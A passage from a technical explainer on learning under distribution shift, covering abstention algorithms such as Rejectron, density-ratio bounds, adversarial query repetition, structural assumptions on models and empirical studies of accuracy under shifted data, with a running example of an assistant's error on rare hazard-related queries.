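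The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h that gets every training label right. It then searches the class for another classifier that also gets every training label right but disagrees with h on more than a share s of the sampled deployment queries. If it finds one, it refuses all queries on which the two disagree and searches again among the rest. It stops when the search fails, after at most 1/s rounds.

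The true classifier is in the class and fits the training labels. If h were wrong on more than a share s of the sample, counting only queries it still answers, the search would not have failed. Rejectron also never refuses a training query, so it refuses few fresh queries from π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under λ is at most 2s and the refusal rate under π is at most s, where

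s = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of queries that the class can label in every possible way. The guarantee contains no density ratio and holds even if π and λ have no queries in common, though Rejectron may then refuse everything. Making s small takes a lot of data. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.10 for 100,000 examples and 0.012 for ten million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order √(d/n) in the worst case.

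Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a faster rate by charging a fixed cost k for each refusal. Their method considers every classifier that fits the training labels and calculates what a pattern of refusals would cost if that classifier were correct. It chooses the pattern whose worst such cost is lowest. The calculation needs neither π nor λ, only the samples. Since the correct classifier is one of the candidates, the real cost cannot exceed the calculated one. The calculated cost is also no higher than it would be for the refusals that someone who knew w would choose. For every c ≥ 1, the expected cost is therefore at most

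k·E_π[(w − c)₊] + c·2d·log₂(3n)/n.

This has the same form as the guarantee in *Conservative classifiers*, with 2d·log₂(3n)/n in place of ε. For the three-class shift with d = 10, n = 100,000 and k = 0.05, the best c gives a limit of 0.021. The guarantee for Rejectron implies a weaker limit of about 0.22, but it holds with 95% probability rather than only on average.

Both papers assume that the correct answers don't change, and their main classification results also assume noiseless labels and a class that contains the target. If the best classifier in the class instead has an error rate of up to η under both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee error and refusal rates both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies this harder problem further. Kalai and Kanade also handle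 noisy labels for linear regression, with an extra term of order log n/√n.

Both algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds the best classifier in the class, which is NP-hard even for many simple classes. Developers could use ordinary neural network training instead, but they would lose the guarantee. The VC dimension of a large network can also exceed n, which makes both bounds vacuous.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends this work to systems that imitate an expert, argues that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or letting the learner decline to act. It also describes a model from Klivans and colleagues in which the learner may reject the whole test distribution instead of individual queries.

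### Adding new queries to training

Developers can use refused queries to find out what the training data lack. *Conservative classifiers* suggests asking people to label some queries of a kind that the system is expected to receive but can't yet classify. Kalai and Kanade warn against using abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data.

If a fraction η of training queries comes from λ and the rest from the old π, the new density ratio is

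λ(x) / ( (1 − η)·π(x) + η·λ(x) ) ≤ 1/η.

With η = 10%, the ratio for hazard-related queries falls from 200 to 9.6. The limit of 10 also holds for every subdivision of the class. For example, the ratio for hazardous chemistry falls from 380 to 9.8.

Widening the training data changes ε as well as the ratio. Take the assistant with losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 on its three classes. Its average excess loss is about 0.0115 on the old training distribution and 0.0214 on the mixture, because hazard-related queries have more weight in the mixture. The largest-ratio bound still falls from a vacuous 2.3 to 0.21. Nobody has retrained the assistant, so its true deployment loss is still 0.111. The bound is tighter because the average loss on the mixture includes more of the errors that matter in deployment.

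To lower the bound further, training has to reduce the loss on the new queries. A bound of 0.01 with η = 10% requires an average loss of 0.001 on the mixture. The developer needs correct answers to the new queries and may need experts to provide them. A model of limited size may also get worse at everyday queries as it improves on the new ones.

A developer who doesn't know λ can take the fraction η from a broad distribution u instead. The ratio is then at most the largest value of λ/u, divided by η. If u gives each of the three classes a third of its weight, the largest λ/u is 1.5, and η = 10% limits the ratio to 15. But this treats each class as a single query, and u is harder to spread over queries that are distinguished in more detail. If u also divides the hazard class evenly among ten topics, chemistry gets a thirtieth of u's weight but makes up 19% of deployment, so λ/u is 5.7 and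 the limit rises to 57.

### Training for any diverse distribution

In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) ask which training distribution is best when λ could be any sufficiently diverse distribution. They measure diversity by entropy, which is highest for the uniform distribution over a bounded domain, and allow any λ whose entropy is within γ nats of that maximum. Equivalently, the KL divergence from λ to the uniform distribution is at most γ.

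Uniform training is provably best in the worst case if the developer can reach the same average error under any training distribution. A predictor with an error rate of 0.1% in uniform training fails on only 0.1% of the domain, but with non-uniform training, the same error rate is compatible with failures on a large part of the domain that was rarely sampled. The proof ignores the assumptions built into a model and errors from finite samples. Uniform training would also be a poor choice for a language model, since almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish.

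If the error rate under uniform training is ε, a simplified version of their bound on the worst deployment error is the smaller of

(γ + ln 2)/ln(1/ε) and ε + √(γ/2).

The first expression is the KL bound from earlier, and it's just as weak here. The sharper version rules out total failure only if the error rate ε is below e^(−γ). A shortfall of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens gives γ = 20, so ε would have to be below two in a billion.

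Uniform samples are rarely available, so Loukas and colleagues also test rebalancing. They estimate the density of the training data and give more weight to examples from sparse regions, usually with a cap on the weights. In simulations with 500 training points, both a more even training distribution and rebalancing reduced the worst-case error. The results on standard benchmarks were mixed:

| Task and test data | Measure | Ordinary training | Basic rebalancing | Best rebalanced version |
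|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photos from new cameras (iWildCam) | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 | 31.5 | 35.5 |
| Wealth estimates for new countries (PovertyMap) | Correlation in the worst subgroup | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Coloured digits, hardest group (ColoredMNIST) | Accuracy | 10.0% | 10.1% | 37.0% |

The best versions compress the data before estimating the density, and two of them also estimate it separately for each label. The gain on animal photos is larger than the variation between runs, but the difference on wealth estimates is not. For animal photos, the accuracies on new and familiar cameras are identical in all four rebalanced versions, which suggests a copying error, so the F1 scores are safer evidence. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose sharply, but it varied by about 11 points and stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. On some other datasets, the density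 estimates were too poor for rebalancing to help.

The best version on the coloured digits also favoured models whose weights had stayed close to their starting values. Loukas and colleagues motivate this with a theorem that bounds the worst deployment error by the training error plus twice the distance the model moved in fine-tuning. The theorem assumes that the starting model guesses all answers with equal probability. Moving some distance from random guessing can reduce the training error by at most that distance, so the bound never falls below the error rate of guessing.

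### Users who search for failures

Loukas and colleagues address natural variety rather than adversarial inputs, and a limit on entropy excludes the simplest attack, in which a user finds a single error and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this attack and tested it on handwritten letters. Half of the test set consisted of ordinary letters, and the other half of nearly identical copies of one misclassified example per letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but never sees the test queries, had an error rate of 77% on this set, compared with 0.8% on a test set where half of the letters were unfamiliar capitals.

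A rule that judges each query separately can't detect repeated queries. For example, *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) presents a rule that refuses a query if it is unusually far from the nearest training example of its predicted class. The rule doesn't require knowing λ, but if the classifier is wrong on a query close to the training data, the rule would accept that query however many times it was repeated.

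Goldwasser and colleagues had more success with a simple classifier trained to distinguish test queries from training queries. With equal numbers of each, the ideal probability that a query comes from the test set is w/(1 + w), where w is the density ratio, so refusing queries whose probability exceeds a threshold amounts to capping w. At a suitable threshold, this gave few errors on the test set and few refusals of ordinary letters.

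Their theoretical guarantee covers a much stronger adversary, who sees the trained classifier and can then replace any number of test queries. It holds because the learner decides what to refuse after seeing the whole batch. Even so, with 100,000 queries, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it allows about 5,900 wrong answers. Kalai and Kanade's version limits the total loss to k for each replaced query plus about 360. Neither guarantee protects against someone who needs only one harmful answer. A chatbot also has to reply before the batch is complete. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking past decisions later, perhaps once a day, which works for removing an offensive image but not for retracting advice someone has already read.

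The ratio is hardest to estimate where it matters most, because a sample of training queries may contain none of the kind an attack uses. The estimate then depends on how the estimator extrapolates. *Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization* trains a model to be less confident on unlabelled test queries, but this requires a sample of the attack. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) compares the data with an idealized distribution instead of λ. It acknowledges that this relies on the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is, so the method may not refuse when the model is confidently wrong.

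Attackers can also make the system refuse other users. By sending many copies of an ordinary question, they can push its density ratio above the cap, and the system will then refuse everyone who asks it. This damage is limited because queries with w > c always have a total training probability below 1/c. With c = 10, attackers could block up to a tenth of ordinary queries. Rejectron resists this attack better because it refuses queries only where classifiers that fit the training data disagree.

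With a broader training mixture, the predictor can be used without estimating ratios for new queries, but the mixture helps only with queries that its designer thought to include. If the added data omit a topic, that topic's share of training falls slightly and its ratio rises. Adding each attack to the training data after it happens lowers the ratio for that attack, but users can switch to a different one.

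Including the prompts attackers start from in the training data gives a partial guarantee. Suppose attackers draw n prompts independently from some distribution and submit the one that the predictor misjudges most. As with best-of-n sampling, this makes no prompt more than n times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. If that distribution supplies a fraction η of the training data, the density ratio is at most n/η. With η = 10% and n = 1,000, the limit is 10,000, so guaranteeing a deployment loss below 0.01 requires an average loss below one in a million on the training mixture. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who learn from each refusal, because they don't draw their prompts independently.

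## Models that transfer better than the bounds say

The exact worst case assumed an adversary who could put errors on any queries. A real predictor comes from a particular class of models, which may contain no function that is nearly perfect on common queries and terrible on rare ones. For example, a straight line can't be wrong at one point without also being wrong nearby. Bounds that use such facts can be thousands of times tighter than those based on W or χ², but they need assumptions about the target, the model or the shift that the density-ratio bounds don't need.

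### Linear models

Suppose the predictor turns each query into a list of features φ(x) and answers θ·φ(x), a weighted sum of them. Suppose the target has the same form with weights θ\*, and write Δ = θ − θ\*. Under squared loss ℓ(x) = (Δ·φ(x))², so

ε = ΔᵀΣ_πΔ and E_λ[ℓ] = ΔᵀΣ_λΔ.

Here Σ_π = E_π[φφᵀ] is the second-moment matrix, which lists the average product of every pair of features under π, and Σ_λ is the same matrix under λ. If Σ_π is invertible, we can substitute u = Σ_π^(1/2)Δ. Then ε is ‖u‖², and

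E_λ[ℓ] = uᵀ( Σ_π^(−1/2) Σ_λ Σ_π^(−1/2) )u ≤ κ·ε,

where κ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. No smaller factor is valid for the whole class, because an error along the top eigenvector makes the two sides equal.

κ never exceeds W, because the largest-ratio bound also applies to the square of any weighted sum of features. It can be far smaller, as in the earlier Gaussian shifts, where the features are 100 coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1 in training.

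| Change in every coordinate | W | 1 + χ² | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves to 0.3 | infinite | about 8,100 | 10 |
| Variance rises to 1.5 | infinite | about 1.8 million | 1.5 |
| Variance rises to 2 | infinite | infinite | 2 |
| Variance falls to 0.5 | about 10¹⁵ | about 1.8 million | 0.5 |

In the first row Σ_π is the identity matrix and Σ_λ is the identity plus mmᵀ, where m is the list of new means. The eigenvalue is 1 + ‖m‖² = 10 in the direction of m and 1 in the other 99 directions. These add up to 109, the trace that determined how much extra data unweighted training needs. An error spread evenly over all directions therefore grows by only 9%, while an error in the direction of m grows tenfold. (Adding an intercept to the model raises the factor in the first row to 10.9 and the one in the last row to 1.)

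*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* gives an example in which W is infinite because the features take discrete values in training but vary continuously in deployment. A linear model may still transfer well because it interpolates between the training values with a straight line.

Here too, a model that learns each class of query separately gains nothing. For the three-class assistant, κ and W are then both 200.

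The other weakness is that the target must be linear. In the first row, the training queries have mean 0 along the direction of m, and the deployment queries have mean 3. Suppose that along this direction the target rises in a straight line up to 3 and is flat after that, while the predictor continues the line. Only 0.13% of training queries lie beyond 3, so ε is about 0.0002. Half of deployment queries lie beyond 3, and the deployment loss is 0.5, which is about 2,500 times ε even though κ is 10.

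### When the simple part shifts most

A similar argument works for some nonlinear models that are a sum of two parts. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* gives the example of a four-legged robot that carries different loads over different terrain. Its designers want to know whether new loads or new terrain will cause more trouble.

Split each query into a part a that affects the answer in a simple way and a part b that affects it in a complicated way. Both the target and the predictor are sums, f\*(a) + g\*(b) and f(a) + g(b). The bound then follows in four steps:

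1. Let β(b) be the average of f(a) − f\*(a) over the training queries that share a given b.
2. Write the predictor's error as U + V, where U = f − f\* − β and V = g − g\* + β.
3. In training, U averages zero for every value of b, and V depends only on b. The product UV therefore averages zero, and ε = E_π[U²] + E_π[V²].
4. In deployment the product may not average zero, but (U + V)² is never more than 2U² + 2V².

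The term V² involves only b, so we need only the largest density ratio of b alone, W_b, to carry it over. This gives

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ 2·( W·E_π[U²] + W_b·E_π[V²] ).

Suppose W is 200 because the loads have changed a great deal, but W_b is only 2. If ε is 0.001 and U² is 1% of ε, the bound is 0.008, compared with 0.2 for the largest-ratio bound.

Training tends to make U² small when f comes from a simple class. In one case the paper's theorem covers, f has a fixed number of parameters and g comes from a much richer class. The average of U² then shrinks roughly as 1/n with the number of examples n, while the guarantee for ε shrinks only as n^(−1/2), so with enough data the shift in a hardly matters.

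The theorem needs bounded functions, a target that is such a sum, and a class for g that can absorb β. The last condition holds if a and b are independent in training, or if both parts are linear and the features are jointly Gaussian. Deep networks don't generally have this additive form, so the paper tested a looser hypothesis on them, measuring a feature's simplicity by how well a network generalizes within the training distribution. In synthetic tasks, image benchmarks and imitation learning, the networks handled shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. This may help explain why ordinary training is hard to beat on benchmarks of shifted data, though the experiments don't give a bound for any particular network.

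### Learning from nearby queries

A predictor can also do well on a rare query by learning from similar ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, labels a query by a vote among the k closest training examples. If the target changes smoothly, training only needs to have included examples close to the query, not the query itself.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, turn this into a measure of coverage. Let B(x, r) be the set of queries within distance r of x, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

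π(B(x, r)) ≥ C·r^γ·λ(B(x, r))

for every radius r up to 1 and essentially every deployment query x. If the density ratio has a finite maximum, γ is 0. But γ can be finite even when W is not:

- Suppose queries lie between 0 and 1, the training density is 3x² and deployment is uniform. Both W and χ² are infinite because training queries are so scarce near 0, but γ is 2.
- Suppose training queries fill a cube evenly and deployment queries all lie on a flat slice through it. The slice has zero probability in training, so no density ratio exists, but γ is 1. In the opposite direction, from the slice to the cube, γ is infinite.

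For one-dimensional queries and a target probability with a bounded slope, the guaranteed excess error of a nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks as n^(−1/(3 + γ)). Halving this error requires 8 times as many examples when γ is 0 and 32 times as many when γ is 2. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even when π and λ are known exactly.

The guarantee depends on the number of examples and the smoothness of the target, so someone who knows only that a finished predictor has a small ε can't use it. In the first example above, an adversary could choose a predictor with an ε of 0.0001 and losses of at most 1 that still has a deployment loss of 0.046, by putting all its errors near 0. A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this only because its error near 0 shrinks as its neighbours there get closer.

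The exponent is determined by the worst-covered deployment query, which can be too pessimistic. Ma and colleagues proposed a similarity measure in separate work that averages over deployment queries instead:

ρ_h = E_λ[ 1/π(B(x, h)) ].

To see why this average matters, consider an estimator that answers x with the mean outcome of all training examples within distance h. If the target's slope is at most S, smoothing adds a squared error of at most S²h². About n·π(B(x, h)) examples fall within that distance, so noise with variance σ² adds roughly σ²/(n·π(B(x, h))). Averaged over deployment, the error is of order

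S²h² + (σ²/n)·ρ_h,

plus a similar term for queries with no neighbours at all. For the density 3x², ρ_h grows as 1/h². With the best h, the squared error then shrinks as n^(−1/2), while the transfer exponent guarantees only n^(−2/5).

Zamolodtchikov (2026) points out in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* that both measures become infinite when queries have no maximum size. He replaces them with the transfer function, which is the average of π(x)^(−γ) over deployment queries, where π(x) is the training density and γ is a free variable, not the transfer exponent. This average becomes infinite when γ exceeds some value γ\*. For a bounded, one-dimensional target with a bounded slope, the squared error can shrink at a rate close to n^(−γ\*) or n^(−2/3), whichever is slower.

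For example, suppose training queries follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and deployment queries follow one with mean 2. Then γ\* is 0.5 and the rate is close to n^(−1/2), although W and χ² are both infinite. If the deployment mean is below 1.5, γ\* exceeds 2/3 and the shift slows learning by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

Gaussians fall outside this theory because their density changes too quickly in the tails. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) uses related conditions that cover Gaussians. For its matching problem, it also allows deployment queries to have heavier tails than training queries.

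Smoothness is a questionable assumption for text. Adding "not" to a question barely changes its spelling but can reverse the right answer, so the assumption holds only under a measure of distance that gives nearby questions similar answers.

### Differences that a class of classifiers can detect

Another approach keeps the total-variation bound but ignores differences between π and λ that couldn't affect any classifier in the class. Kpotufe and Martinet trace this idea to Ben-David and colleagues (2010). Suppose the answers are yes or no, and some classifier in the class gets all of them right. The queries on which the chosen classifier is wrong are then those on which two members of the class disagree. Let d be the largest value of |λ(A) − π(A)| over all such disagreement sets A. It follows that

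error rate in deployment ≤ error rate in training + d.

If no classifier in the class is always right, the bound needs an extra term equal to the error of any one member on π plus its error on λ. The bound is therefore useful only if a single classifier in the class could do well on both.

The total variation distance is the same maximum taken over every possible set, so d is never larger. In the example where 100 Gaussian means move by 0.3, the total variation distance is 0.87. There, d is 0.12 if the class contains only cutoffs on the first coordinate, but 0.87 if it contains every linear classifier, because one of those separates queries along the direction of the shift.

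Like total variation, d adds to the training error and doesn't shrink as the predictor improves. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. In the example of the cube and its middle slice, d is at least 0.5 for linear classifiers, which makes the bound nearly useless even though a nearest-neighbour classifier would learn to do well on the slice.

### Limits on the shape of the shift

Developers may know something about the shift instead of the model, such as a rough estimate of the density ratio that ranks queries correctly even if its values are wrong. In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) use such a ranking to restrict the adversary. They assume that the true ratio w never falls as the estimated ratio rises (it is "isotonic" in the estimate) and that the KL divergence from λ to π is below some limit.

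The ranking prevents the adversary from picking out individual failures. Suppose a predictor fails on 1% of training queries, and the failures are equally common at every value of the estimated ratio. With only a cap of 100 on w, every deployment query could be a failure. Under the isotonic constraint, the failure rate stays at 1%, because making one query more common makes every other query with the same estimate more common by the same factor. If the failures all have low estimates, the constraint keeps the rate at or below 1%.

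Gui and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with adjusted losses, so it is almost as easy to solve. They tested the method on wine ratings, with white wines as the available data and red wines as the deployment population. They aimed to give each wine a range that would contain its true rating 90% of the time. Ranges set on white wines alone contained red wines' true ratings less often than that. Weighting by the estimated ratio didn't fully fix this, because the estimate was imperfect. A KL limit alone gave extremely wide ranges. The full method, which combines the KL limit with the ranking, reached 90% with much narrower ranges.

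The ranking has to be accurate for the queries affected by the shift. If the estimate puts hazard-related queries near the bottom because the sample contained so few of them, the constraint rules out the shift that actually occurs.

### Accuracy under natural shifts

These assumptions are hard to check for a large neural network, so researchers also measure transfer directly. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin.

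Nobody knows the density ratio between the old and new images. Since the two sets share few images, a bound based on W would probably have been vacuous. The actual losses of accuracy were serious but far from total failure.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) also found that accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data across many kinds of model, in tasks that included satellite images and photos of wild animals. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from new hospitals, where two models with about the same accuracy on familiar data could differ widely in accuracy on the shifted data.

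Even a perfect correlation wouldn't replace testing, because researchers need labelled examples from the shifted distribution to fit the line, and a new shift may have a different line or none.

Models in use don't always transfer well either. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals use it, and an outside evaluation found that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

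### Changed queries or changed answers

A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show what caused it. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there but only 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds the model already often got wrong in West Virginia, or of kinds that were rare in its training data. Or people with the same recorded characteristics might be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Only the last explanation would break the assumption of unchanged answers, on which every bound so far depends.

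To separate the explanations, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives each query a weight proportional to

π(x)·λ(x) / ( π(x) + λ(x) ).

It favours queries that are common in both places. The change in average loss from π to λ is then the sum of three steps:

| Step | What changes | Possible remedy if the step is large |
|---|---|---|
| From π to S, with the old answers | Hard but familiar queries become more common | Reweight the training data |
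| From old to new answers, on S | The right answers change | Collect new labels, or add features that explain the change |
| From S to λ, with the new answers | Queries that were rare or absent in training become common | Collect examples of those queries |

The developer needs some labelled examples from deployment, but fewer than training a new model would take. The weights come from a classifier that learns to tell training queries from deployment queries. Relative to π, the weights are proportional to w/(1 + w), which is always below 1, so a few examples with a huge w can't dominate the estimate as they can in importance weighting.

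For the three-class assistant, S consists of 81% everyday, 18.8% technical and 0.25% hazard-related queries. Suppose the right answers are certain, so loss equals excess loss. With the earlier losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the average loss rises from 0.0115 to 0.111. The first step accounts for 0.0016 of the increase, the second for none and the third for 0.098. The decomposition correctly attributes the increase mainly to queries that were rare in training.

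It is much less reliable at detecting changed answers to rare queries. Suppose the right answers to hazard-related questions also change, and the loss on them rises from 0.5 to 0.6, adding 0.02 to the deployment loss. Because these queries make up only 0.25% of S, the second step is 0.00025, and nearly all of the increase appears in the third step. A developer who read the table literally would collect more examples of these queries, which would help, but would not learn that the old labels had become wrong.

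The first and third steps can also cancel, in which case the overall change in accuracy doesn't reveal them. In another employment example, Cai and colleagues compare people aged 25 or under with people aged 18 or over, so the shared distribution consists mostly of people aged 18 to 25. The model is less accurate on this shared group than on either full group. Hardly anyone under 18 has a job, so their employment is easy to predict, while people aged 18 to 25 may be working or studying.

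If the two distributions barely overlap, the estimates for S are noisy because they depend on a few examples. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether the classifier can separate training from deployment queries with high confidence. A feature that only records which dataset an example came from would make the overlap zero, so the developer must leave such features out.

### What a successful test covers

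A test on shifted queries measures the average loss over a new distribution, and the earlier bounds apply to that average too. If a predictor does well on several test distributions, it does well on any mixture of them, because the loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses. For any other deployment distribution, the developer again needs a density ratio, now between deployment and the mixture of tests, or one of the assumptions above about the model or the shift.

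Suppose a developer tests the three-class assistant on equal numbers of everyday and technical queries, with no hazard-related queries. The assistant seems to transfer very well, because its average loss is 0.015, only 1.3 times the training average of 0.0115, although technical queries are five times as common as in training. Its loss in deployment, where hazard-related queries do occur, is 0.111. The density ratio of deployment to test is infinite for those queries. Repeating the test with more everyday and technical queries would estimate the 0.015 more precisely but would not reveal the failures on hazard-related ones.
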